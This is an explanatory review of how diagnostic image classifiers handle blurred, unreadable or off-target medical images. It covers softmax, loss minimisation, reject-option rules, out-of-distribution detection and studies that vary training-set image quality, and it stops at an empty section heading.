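# Training diagnostic models on low-quality or off-target images: do they learn to accept inputs they should reject?

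## What it means for a diagnostic model to accept or reject an image

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that takes a medical image, such as a photograph of a mole or a chest X-ray, and outputs a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Developers train it on images already labelled with a diagnosis, adjusting its internal numbers until its scores match the labels. Clinics, screening programmes and phone apps then feed it new images, many of which are blurred, dark, noisy or aimed at the wrong place. In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of an AI Support Tool*, Vodrahalli, Ko and colleagues (2022) collected 1,700 photographs that patients had sent to Stanford's health service for remote skin consultations, and 37.6% were not good enough for a clinician to make a decision.

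A diagnostic model accepts an image when it outputs a diagnosis, and rejects the image when it withholds a diagnosis and flags the image for a retake or human review. Developers often leave bad images in the training set, or add them on purpose, so that the model performs better on the kinds of images it receives in practice. The same training may also make the model give diagnoses for images that show nothing to diagnose.

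### Why a classifier always has an answer

Most classifiers that choose one diagnosis from a list end with the same step. For $K$ possible diagnoses the network computes $K$ raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

Every $p_k$ is above zero, and they sum to one. The model's diagnosis is the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is its confidence. Suppose a skin classifier has three classes (melanoma, ordinary mole, benign keratosis) and someone photographs a wall. The network does arithmetic on pixel values, so the wall gets raw scores like any other picture, say 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. Softmax turns these into 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, so the model outputs melanoma with 73% confidence.

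The model gives the same answer even if the wall triggers only weak responses. Subtracting 10 from each raw score shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the answer is still melanoma at 73%. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so a poor fit to every diagnosis cannot show up as a low total. Every image therefore gets a diagnosis unless a developer adds a rule that withholds low-confidence answers or an output for "no diagnosis".

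One patient can have several findings at once, so chest X-ray models often pass each raw score separately through a sigmoid function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The resulting scores need not sum to one, and all of them can be low. In the usual set-up, low scores everywhere mean a healthy chest, which is a diagnosis rather than a rejection of the image. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, describe how a lung model could be given a knee X-ray and find lung disease in it, if a patient has several body parts X-rayed and staff mix up the labels. They added a separate "no finding" output to their classifier so that a healthy chest and an image of something else would no longer call for the same scores.

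Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, can decline to answer without any added components, but they may not do so. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, on 200 skin images with the main lesion masked. When the prompt asked directly for a diagnosis, the model failed to abstain in 88% of cases and defaulted to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. When the prompt asked for a description before the diagnosis, it abstained in 72%. Whether the model accepts an image therefore depends partly on the prompt.

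### Three kinds of bad image

A poor but readable image has visible defects, but an expert can still make the diagnosis from it. The model should diagnose such an image, because rejecting it would put the patient through an unnecessary second photograph or visit.

An image is unreadable, or "ungradable" in eye screening, if an expert cannot make the diagnosis from it. The model should reject such an image because the disease may well be present, and "no disease" would then be false reassurance.

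An off-target image may be sharp, but it misses the structure in question or shows another body part or object. The model should reject it too.

Dermatologists made nearly the same distinctions when they labelled 36,509 phone photographs for *Explainable Image Quality Assessments in Teledermatological Photography* (Jalaboi, Winther and Galimzianova, 2022). If they could diagnose the image, they entered a diagnosis code. Otherwise they chose "no skin", "healthy skin" or "poor quality", and for poor quality they gave a reason such as blur, bad light or bad framing. The "healthy skin" label is ambiguous because the person may have nothing wrong or the camera may have missed the lesion, and it is impossible to tell which from the photograph alone.

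A model should reject both unreadable and off-target images, but the difference between them matters for measurement. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish changes to an image that preserve its true class from changes that introduce a new class. Blur preserves the true class, since a blurred melanoma is still a melanoma even when nobody could tell from the picture. An unreadable image therefore still has a correct diagnosis, which a model can guess by luck. A photograph of a wall has no correct diagnosis, so any skin diagnosis a model gives it is wrong.

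### How experts grade quality

The best-known scale for retinal photographs comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Retinal Image Quality Assessment Networks in Different Color-spaces*. Two experts graded the quality of images from EyePACS, a large collection of photographs with grades for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes). A "good" image has no quality defects and shows every sign of retinopathy clearly. A "usable" image has slight defects, but an ophthalmologist can still identify the lesions, the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and the macula (the centre of sharp vision). A usable image can have uneven lighting if more than 80% of it remains readable. A "reject" image does not allow a full and reliable diagnosis. This grade includes any image in which the disc or the macula is invisible. The resulting dataset, EyeQ, has 28,792 images.

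"Usable" is close to "poor but readable". "Reject" matches "unreadable" less closely, because Fu and colleagues defined the labels for eye disease in general. An image with a hidden optic disc is useless for diagnosing glaucoma but may still show retinopathy clearly, and many "reject" images do have a retinopathy grade. The grades also suggest that patients with rejected images are not a random sample. In the test set, 199 of the 3,220 "reject" images (6.2%) have the most severe grade, compared with 65 of the 8,470 "good" images (0.8%). If the grades are right, patients with rejected images need follow-up because they are more likely than most to be seriously ill.

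Dermatology studies tend to judge a photograph by whether a clinician could act on it, rather than by a checklist of structures. Vodrahalli and colleagues used grades from A to F and counted only A and B as adequate for a clinical decision. On this approach, a blurred background is acceptable if the lesion is sharp, and the quality needed depends on the type of lesion or rash. The researchers state that these grades are subjective because they depend on how comfortable a clinician is making the assessment.

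All of these grades are uncertain, partly because the rules differ. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes in Alexandria* describes a rule that fails a retinal photograph if more than a third of it is impossible to assess, or if poor field, exposure or focus prevents proper grading. A photograph that is a quarter in shadow could pass that rule and fail EyeQ's 80% rule. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study from Liberia, uses three grades, as EyeQ does, but it counts the middle grade as ungradable, while EyeQ counts it as readable.

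Graders also disagree when they apply the same rule. Their agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* cites values of 0.58 to 0.64 between retinal specialists judging whether an image is gradable. It also cites a study with a kappa of 0.83, in which graders' agreement with their own earlier judgements was 0.48 in one case and 0.85 in another. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* reports higher values, from 0.72 to 0.96. The 0.96 deserves some caution because it appears beside a percentage agreement of 72.7%. Kappa cannot exceed percentage agreement on the same judgements, so the two numbers must describe different things.

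Experts also disagree about the quality of images other than eye images. Three dermatologists in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues agreed on 70–85% of good-or-poor labels. In *Diagnostic Image Quality Assessment and Classification in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Nakarmi and colleagues (2019) had two radiology experts sort about 2,100 abdominal MRI slices into non-diagnostic, diagnostic and excellent. The two disagreed significantly, and the paper includes a plainly non-diagnostic slice labelled "diagnostic" and a plainly diagnostic slice labelled "non-diagnostic". Off-target images are easier to label consistently. In the test set of Jalaboi and colleagues, pairs of dermatologists reached an agreement score (F1, where 1 is perfect) of 0.92 on "no skin" and 0.67 on "poor quality".

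Disagreement between graders limits how precisely anyone can measure wrongful acceptance. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, a Kenyan study, followed up 105 retinal images that one grader had called ungradable. Both of the other graders considered 30 of them gradable. A model that accepted only those 30 would agree with the majority on all 105 images, but would be wrong on 29% of them by the first grader's labels. Fu and colleagues discarded images with ambiguous labels, which makes the scores cleaner but removes the cases where it is hard to decide whether to accept an image.

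### Counting the errors

A quality filter is a separate model that screens images before the diagnostic classifier sees them. Khalid, Abdulwahab and colleagues, in *Efficient Fundus Image Gradeability Approach Based on Deep Reconstruction-Classification Network*, tested one on the EyeQ test set, with "good" and "usable" merged into readable:

| Expert grade | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
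|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 353 | 2,867 | 3,220 |
| Readable | 12,432 | 597 | 13,029 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of unreadable or off-target images that the filter accepts for diagnosis, here 353 / 3,220, or 11.0%. The false rejection rate is the share of readable, on-target images that it rejects, here 597 / 13,029, or 4.6%. Neither rate depends on how common bad images are, but the share of bad images among those accepted does. Of the 12,785 images that this filter accepts, 2.8% are unreadable or off-target. If half of all incoming images were such images, that share would rise to about 10% at the same two error rates.

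Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly identifies. Both depend on what counts as positive. With "unreadable" as the positive class, the filter has a sensitivity of 89.0% (one minus the false acceptance rate) and a specificity of 95.4%. Khalid and colleagues used "gradable" as the positive class, so their two figures are swapped. For a diagnostic classifier, positive normally means that the patient has the disease, so sensitivity and specificity don't measure whether the model should have answered at all.

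The same goes for AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the decision threshold changes. AUC equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier whose AUC falls to 0.5 on unreadable images still returns a diagnosis for each of them.

These figures depend on how rejected images are counted. The Liberian study left ungradable images out of its accuracy analysis, which is common. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a stricter rule called "intention to diagnose", under which a withheld answer counts as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. If a model rejects the images of 20 out of 100 patients with a disease and detects the disease in 72 of the other 80, its sensitivity is 90% when the rejected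 images are excluded and 72% under the strict rule. If the model instead guessed on those 20 images and got 10 right, its sensitivity under the strict rule would be 82%. The rule guards against inflated accuracy figures, but it also gives a higher score to a model that guesses on images it should reject, so it can't replace the false acceptance rate.

The two acceptance measures should be read together, as *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* shows. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four models to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with "none of the above" as an extra option. They then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph, a blank image or no image at all. Averaged over these three conditions, the false acceptance rate (how often a model still chose a category) was 100% for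 MedGemma-4B, 79% for Lingshu-7B, 9% for InternVL3-8B and 8% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The last two models differed much more on real mammograms, where Qwen2-VL-7B chose "none of the above" 63% of the time, against 14% for InternVL3-8B. If those mammograms were readable, these are false rejection rates, and Qwen2-VL-7B's low false acceptance rate mostly reflects a tendency to choose "none of the above" whatever the input.

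### Reading an image or merely answering

A model that "copes with poor images" may read them correctly, which is robustness, or it may only keep returning diagnoses. Jaeger and colleagues treat robustness (preventing errors) and failure detection (catching the errors that remain) as separate tasks. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) apply this distinction to medicine in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*. They call a wrong answer with a high confidence score a silent failure. One example is a malignant skin lesion that looks smooth and pale, like a benign one, after they brighten the image.

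A wrongful acceptance differs slightly from a wrong answer, because a model that should have rejected an image may still happen to answer correctly. Jaeger and colleagues argue that a detector should catch a classifier's actual errors, and that labelling inputs as "outliers" is a poor substitute. That seems right for poor but readable images, since there is no reason to reject an image that the model classifies well. It works less well when the image no longer contains the evidence needed for a diagnosis. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, took 346 skin images that MedGemma had classified correctly and degraded them step by step until each was entirely black. Although the prompt offered an option to abstain, MedGemma answered "actinic keratosis" for all 346 black images, and this was the correct diagnosis for 64 of them. An accuracy score counts those 64 answers as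 correct even though the black images contained no diagnostic information.

A rejection also doesn't necessarily show that the model has recognized an image as unusable. When Hao and Floresca gave MedGemma 256 black images in place of retinal photographs, it abstained every time, as it should, but it never abstained when they reversed the order of the answer options.

The ambiguity is harder to resolve with real photographs. Fu and colleagues trained three retinopathy classifiers on EyePACS images of every quality. One of them, DenseNet121, was 91.5% accurate on "usable" images and 90.2% accurate on "reject" images. Some "reject" images show retinopathy clearly enough to grade, so part of the 90.2% may come from detecting visible disease. A network might also pick up signs that experts miss. To show that, it would have to do better than a guess made without seeing the image, on images that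 experts cannot grade for retinopathy. EyeQ's "reject" label does not separate those images from the others. The classifiers had no way to decline an image, so their false acceptance rate on any unreadable images in the set was necessarily 100%.

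## Theory: what a model learns from an image that does not show enough to diagnose

An unreadable image can have a correct label. A hospital may photograph a retina twice, get one blurred picture and one sharp one, and file both under the diagnosis that a doctor made from the sharp one. If both pictures go into a training set, the network is trained to give that diagnosis for the blurred picture, which contains no evidence for it. Its output for the next blurred picture then depends largely on the loss function, the formula that measures how far its outputs are from the labels.

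### The output that minimises the loss

Most classifiers are trained to minimize the average cross-entropy loss over all training images. For one image with label $y$, the loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to that label. A probability of 0.9 for the labelled diagnosis gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303.

Consider a set of unreadable images that show nothing about the disease, so that the network has no basis for giving them different outputs. A share $q$ of them comes from patients with the disease, and the model outputs the same disease probability $v$ for all of them. The average loss is

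$$L(v)=-q\log v-(1-q)\log(1-v)$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dv}=-\frac{q}{v}+\frac{1-q}{1-v}$$

The slope is negative when $v$ is below $q$, zero when $v=q$ and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the output equals the share of patients with the disease. The same holds for any number of diagnoses. If a share $q_k$ of the images has label $k$, the average loss splits into two parts:

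$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k+\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The model's outputs do not affect the first sum on the right. The second sum is zero when every $p_k$ equals $q_k$, and positive otherwise.

Statisticians call a loss with this property "proper". *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives the two-class version, and *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) uses the multi-class version. The Brier score, which penalises squared errors, is also proper, so switching to it would leave the best output unchanged.

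The best output for an unreadable image is therefore the disease rate among the unreadable training images. This may differ from the rate in the whole training set, because a network can often detect blur even when it cannot detect disease.

Suppose 6% of the unreadable training images come from patients with the disease. The model then outputs "healthy" with 94% confidence for an unreadable image. If the developer withholds any diagnosis below 90% confidence, the image passes, and the patient is reported as healthy based on an image that shows nothing. If the rate is 25%, the model outputs "healthy" with 75% confidence and the same rule rejects the image. The images can look equally blank in both cases, and the results differ only because the disease was more common among the patients with unreadable training images in the second case.

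A more cautious output would raise the training loss. In the 6% case, the average loss is 0.227 when the model outputs 94% "healthy" and 0.693 when it outputs 50%, so training moves it away from 50%. The 94% is also correct as a probability, since 94 of every 100 such patients are healthy. It measures how often the diagnosis will be right, and a guess of "healthy" is often right when the disease is rare.

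Models that score each finding separately have the same weakness. In *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) built a rejection rule for four chest findings based on entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5 and falls towards zero as it nears 0 or 1. The rule accepts an X-ray if at least one of the four findings has low entropy. Edema (fluid in the lungs) was present in 1.6% of their images. If a model predicted a 1.6% probability of edema for an unreadable X-ray, the entropy would be 12% of its maximum, which might be low enough for the rule to accept the X-ray, depending on the threshold.

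### Chow's rule and the cost of a mistake

A 90% threshold implies a view about costs. Chow worked out the best rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in modern form. A wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs $c$. If the top diagnosis has probability $p_{\max}$, giving it has an expected cost of $1-p_{\max}$, so the rule is to reject when

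$$p_{\max}\le 1-c$$

A threshold of 90% corresponds to $c=0.1$, which means a retake is a tenth as bad as a wrong diagnosis. The unreadable image has a 6% disease risk, so calling it healthy has an expected loss of 0.06. That is below 0.1, so Chow's rule accepts the image.

The weak point is the assumption that all mistakes cost the same, when missing a disease is usually far worse than referring a healthy patient. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, describe the general rule, which is to find the diagnosis with the lowest expected cost and reject the image if even that cost exceeds the cost of rejecting. Suppose that a miss costs 10, a false referral costs 1 and a retake costs 0.2:

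| Disease probability | Cost of "healthy" | Cost of referral | Cost of retake | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | "Healthy" |
| 6% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 | Retake |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 | Retake |
| 95% | 9.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | Referral |

In the 6% case, a retake is now clearly the best choice. With these penalties, the model should flag the image for a retake whenever the disease probability is between 2% and 80%.

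Realistic penalties therefore fix the 6% case, but not the problem in general. If only 1% of patients with unreadable images have the disease, as could happen in screening for a rare condition, the rule still accepts these images and classifies them as healthy.

The table also leaves out what happens after the retake. Suppose a blurred picture and a sharp picture of a faint spot both give a 6% probability of disease. A sharp retake of the blurred picture will probably settle the question, with a total expected loss of little more than 0.2. A retake of the sharp picture will show the same spot, so it adds 0.2 to the original expected loss of 0.6. A retake is therefore right only for the blurred picture, but a rule that uses only the disease probability gives the same decision for both. The system needs a separate measure of whether the image is readable.

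Some clinics cannot say how much worse a missed cancer is than a second photograph. For such cases, Franc and colleagues consider a system that accepts as many images as possible while keeping the average loss from errors among them below a limit. They prove that the best strategy again accepts images in order of expected loss, starting with the lowest. It would therefore accept an unreadable image with a 6% risk before a readable one with a 20% risk.

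### When only some bad images have a reject label

A developer can give the classifier a reject class, an extra output trained on images that should receive no diagnosis. If every unreadable training image had the reject label, the best output for such an image would be "reject" with probability 1. Real labels are less consistent, because graders disagree about quality and large datasets often combine sources with different rules.

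Suppose that 30% of the unreadable images are labelled "reject" and the other 70% have a diagnosis, with the same 6% disease rate as before. The loss-minimising scores are 0.30 for "reject", $0.70\times0.94\approx0.66$ for "healthy" and $0.70\times0.06\approx0.04$ for the disease. "Healthy" has the highest score, so the model accepts the image even though the training set contains many correct examples of rejection. "Reject" scores highest only when more than about 48% of the unreadable images are labelled "reject".

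This result depends on one diagnosis being much more common than the others. If the remaining 70% were spread evenly over five diagnoses, each would score 0.14 and "reject" would score highest, at 0.30.

Even an incomplete set of reject labels can help if the developer keeps the confidence threshold. A score of 0.66 is below the 0.90 threshold, so the model would withhold the diagnosis. In this example, giving the reject label to just 5% of the unreadable images would be enough, because "healthy" would then score 0.893. The benefit disappears if the developer drops the reject output and rescales the other scores to sum to one, which brings "healthy" back to 0.94.

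These figures depend on the reject labels being spread at random over images that look alike. If one hospital labelled all its unreadable images as rejects and another labelled none, a network that can tell the hospitals' cameras apart could learn to reject blurred images from the first hospital and accept those from the second.

### Memorising individual images

If the network gives every unreadable image the same output, its average loss on them cannot fall below 0.227 in the 6% example. To go lower, it has to distinguish the images from one another. It can do this without any visible sign of disease, because each image has its own specks of dust, borders and noise. A large network can memorize which label goes with these details.

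Networks have ample capacity to memorise labels that the images do not support. *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (2020) notes that they can reach 100% accuracy on their training data even when the labels are random. It also shows networks memorising labels with 80% noise despite dropout and weight decay, two standard methods for preventing such overfitting. Even if the label of an unreadable image is correct, it acts like a random label for the network because nothing visible predicts it.

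Memorisation matters most where the label frequency alone would have led to a rejection. With a 25% disease rate, the loss-minimising output is 75% "healthy", which is below the 90% threshold. But a network that has memorised its training images may assign close to 100% to each image's own label. A new unreadable image could then get a very confident score for either diagnosis, depending on which memorised image it resembles.

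How far this goes depends on the training procedure. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) lists evidence that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise, which suggests that stopping training early would leave the outputs closer to the label frequencies. Data augmentation, which means showing the network altered copies of each image, also seems to help. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues found that networks trained with augmentation on entirely random labels still learned useful features. They argue that augmentation makes the harmful kind of memorisation infeasible because the network lacks the capacity to store so many variants. The risk should therefore be highest with a small dataset, little augmentation and many passes over the same images.

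Suppressing all memorisation could make a model worse at diagnosing rare diseases. The same survey describes a theory that networks must memorise rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy, and a rare disease may appear only a few times in a training set.

### Image quality as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Image quality can become a shortcut if sicker patients tend to have worse images, as the EyeQ grades suggest they do.

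Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that often produces unreadable images, and 95% of the patients with such images have pneumonia. The loss-minimising output for an unreadable image is then "pneumonia" with 95% confidence. This passes the 90% threshold, and with the costs used above, a referral also has a lower expected cost than a retake. The error becomes visible when the model moves to an outpatient clinic where a worn-out machine blurs every image and only 5% of patients have pneumonia. The model still outputs "pneumonia" for each of them, and 19 out of 20 of those diagnoses are wrong.

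Differences in quality can also help a network tell unreadable images apart. If the portable machine leaves a typical grain, the network can score grainy images higher than other unreadable ones. In a test at the same hospital, its AUC on unreadable images would then be above the 0.5 expected by chance, as if it were finding signs of disease that experts miss. Researchers can look for such signals by training models on images with the lesion hidden.

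The shortcut could also affect images that the model should accept. If blur raises the pneumonia score, it may raise the score for a blurry but readable X-ray of healthy lungs, even though the image shows enough to rule out pneumonia.

### Why detectors of unfamiliar images miss familiar bad ones

A developer who distrusts confidence scores can add out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this novelty rejection and distinguishes it from ambiguity rejection, in which a system withholds an answer because the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and label. One cause is that the input lacks the necessary information.

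A model that has seen only sharp images could plausibly reject an unreadable one as novel. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024), a survey, lists blur, poor contrast and overexposure among the causes of a shift away from the training data. But it defines that shift relative to the training set, so blur stops being a shift once the training set contains plenty of it.

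A simple formula shows how the signal disappears. Some detectors estimate how densely the training images cluster around a new image $x$, and flag it if the density is low. If a share $s$ of the training images is blurred, the density is

$$p_{\text{train}}(x)=(1-s)\,p_{\text{sharp}}(x)+s\,p_{\text{blurred}}(x)$$

For a clearly blurred image, $p_{\text{sharp}}(x)$ is close to zero. If no training images are blurred, the total density is also close to zero, and the detector flags the image. If a tenth of them are blurred ($s=0.1$), the density is a tenth of what it would be if they all were. A factor of ten is small compared with the difference between a typical density and one near zero, so the image will probably pass.

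Other detectors train several networks and flag images on which they disagree. This fails in a similar way, because networks that have learned the 6% disease rate will agree that an unreadable image has a roughly 94% chance of being "healthy". Hong and colleagues describe a common division of uncertainty into a part due to lack of knowledge, which more training data can reduce, and a part inherent in the data, which it cannot. Adding unreadable images to the training set reduces the first part, because the networks learn what such images look like and how often their patients are ill. The inherent part remains, but it is small when 94% of the patients are healthy.

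A knee X-ray still looks unlike the training data when that data includes blurred chest X-rays, so a detector may still catch off-target images after it has stopped catching blurred ones. A developer can also fit the detector to readable images only, while training the diagnostic classifier on all the images. Hendrickx and colleagues call this a separated rejector. The choice of reference images therefore matters when judging a detector, for instance in a segmentation study (where a model outlines structures) whose poor images resembled the model's training data.

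### Where real networks depart from the argument

The loss calculation applies to a network that reaches the minimum loss, which real networks may not do. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, a simple classifier whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve. One class has values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally common, so the correct output is 0.5 throughout. The curve cannot stay flat across that range, so the model leans towards one class or the other without evidence.

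Deep networks are much more flexible. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is close to calibrated (its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies) when no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss much. They suggest this is why recent image classifiers trained on massive datasets are often well calibrated, while earlier ones that fitted small datasets perfectly were not. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) likewise describes models trained on little data as far from reaching the theoretical guarantee. The predictions of a medical classifier trained on a few thousand images may therefore be further from the label frequencies than the worked examples suggest.

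A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on unreadable images. Suppose it assigns a 94% probability of "healthy" to each of 1,000 readable and 100 unreadable images. If 960 patients in the readable group and 74 in the unreadable group are healthy, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, because 1,034 of 1,100 is exactly 94%. Yet 26% of the patients with unreadable images have the disease.

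Such errors also undermine Chow's rule, which assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to set the threshold from a model's error rates on test data. This is sensible, but a test set without unreadable images cannot be used to measure how many of them the threshold accepts.

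A model trained only on clean images may also accept unreadable ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence almost always approaches 100% as all the input values are multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$. ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero, and in a network built from them each raw score eventually becomes a straight-line function of $\alpha$. The gaps between the scores then almost always keep growing, and softmax converts larger gaps into higher confidence. With two diagnoses and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, for example, the confidence is 62% at $\alpha=1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha=10$.

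Hein and colleagues point out that this theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so their measurements are more relevant. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new photographs of the same kinds, 82.5% on smoothed random noise, and 80.0% on pictures of house numbers. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the new photographs would also have accepted 82% of the noise images. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the equivalent threshold would have accepted none of the noise images.

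In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a more orderly pattern across eight datasets, in which outputs tended to move towards the training set's overall label frequencies as inputs became less familiar. Unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed internal constants increasingly determined the output. They also found exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and state that they cannot yet predict when the pattern will hold.

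*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts that a network's outputs can either run away or drift to a constant. It limits its claim about runaway outputs to networks that predict an unbounded number and lack normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a range. It argues that drifting to a constant is in one respect more dangerous, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion.

In medical models, the effect of this drift depends on how common each diagnosis is. If ten classes are equally common, an unfamiliar image gets a confidence of only about 10% for each. If 95% of patients in a screening dataset are healthy, the same drift produces a prediction of "healthy" with 95% confidence. A model that has never seen a blurred image could then accept one just as readily as a model trained on many. Leaving unreadable images out of the training set would still help by keeping them unfamiliar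 to a detector.

Kang and colleagues also tried to make the fallback output a refusal by training networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar, whereas standard classifiers almost never abstained. The same rewards would not work for a dataset with 94% healthy patients, because always choosing "healthy" earns an average of $0.94-4\times0.06=0.70$. The penalty for a wrong answer would have to exceed about 15.7 for abstaining to be the better fallback.

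Bad images in the training set can also lower confidence if they come with a suitable target. Hein and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network on equal numbers of photographs and noise images. The target for each noise image was equal probability for all ten classes. The network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the value expected from the loss calculation, and its error rate on normal photographs stayed at 8.87%. Its confidence also fell on house numbers, which were not in the training set, from 80.0% to 32.7%, but barely changed on photographs of other objects, from 76.4% to 76.1%. Noise may therefore be a poor substitute for real unreadable scans, which look much more like the images that the model should diagnose.

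## Experiments that change the share of poor images in the training set

If unreadable training images teach a network to guess, a model trained with them should treat new unreadable images differently from a model trained without them. The direct test is to train the same network on different mixes of images and try every version on the same photographs. Several groups have done roughly this with real clinical images, but they were all interested in accuracy. Their definitions of a poor image also range from a blurred photograph that a specialist can still diagnose to an X-ray that counts as poor only because a computer had difficulty classifying it. These different definitions account for some of the apparent disagreement between the groups.

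### Adding poor images that still show the disease

*Comparison of deep learning systems and cornea specialists in detecting corneal diseases* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) used slit-lamp photographs, which doctors take through a microscope with a narrow beam of light to examine the front of the eye. The researchers had already trained one system on high-quality photographs only. They trained a new one on both high- and low-quality photographs, then tested both systems and a group of cornea specialists on low-quality ones. The specialists and the new system each did better than the older system, and a senior specialist did better than both systems.

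The specialists could outperform a computer on blurred photographs only if the photographs still contained some sign of the disease, so a network could learn something from them too. At least part of the gain from mixed training is therefore probably real robustness. Adding poor photographs makes the training set larger as well as more varied, so some of the gain could also come from having more images.

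Li and colleagues recommend adding low-quality images "with sufficient diagnostic certainty", in practice poor but readable ones. The network can lower its loss on such an image by finding the faint signs that support the label, without having to predict from the disease rate or memorise specks of dust. Following the recommendation requires someone to review the poor images first and set aside the undiagnosable ones. The study supports training on poor but readable photographs, but it compares diagnostic performance and doesn't show how either system would handle a photograph that should be rejected.

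Real poor images with a trustworthy diagnosis are scarce, so some developers make their own. *Automated diagnosis of keratitis from low-quality slit-lamp images* uses a program to add simulated defects to good photographs.

### Prostate scans in three training mixes

Tang, Rajwa and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Clinical Image Quality on Efficient Foundation Model Finetuning*, varied the mix more systematically. They started with ProFound, a network that had already learned general features of prostate MRI from large collections of scans, and fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a smaller labelled dataset of 483 cases from 21 centres. Expert radiologists had rated each case on PI-QUAL, the standard quality scale for prostate MRI. The 452 high-quality cases were good enough to rule out every significant lesion. The other 31 were not good enough to identify every significant lesion,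 but the paper does not separate poor but readable scans from unreadable ones, and both fit that description.

They fine-tuned the network for four tasks. Three used PI-RADS, a score from 1 to 5 for how likely a scan is to show significant cancer. The network had to predict the exact score, whether it was at least 3 (the usual threshold for further investigation), or whether it was at least 4. The fourth task was to predict whether the Gleason score, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope, was 3+4 or higher.

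A radiologist assigns a PI-RADS score by looking at the scan, so the label of a poor scan reflects the radiologist's interpretation of that poor scan. A Gleason score comes from tissue, so it can be correct even when the scan shows nothing. In both kinds of task, every low-quality case kept its ordinary label, and none was labeled "reject".

Because there were so few low-quality cases, Tang and colleagues made rotated and slightly shifted copies until each training set had 1,080 entries:

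| Training mix | Distinct high-quality cases | Distinct low-quality cases | Entries after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 180 | 16 | 540 high, 540 low |
| High-quality only | 180 | 0 | 1,080 high |
| Low-quality only | 0 | 16 | 1,080 low |

The 16 low-quality scans made up 8% of the distinct cases in the mixed set but half of the training examples. Each appeared about 34 times in the set, and training made 100 passes through it, so the network was trained on each low-quality case about 3,400 times, compared with 300 times for each high-quality case. This repetition favours memorisation, and so does the small variation between copies. The copies were rotated by up to 15 degrees, but the stated shift was at most 0.15 mm, and one pixel in these scans is 0.5 mm wide.

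### Why the best mix depended on the task

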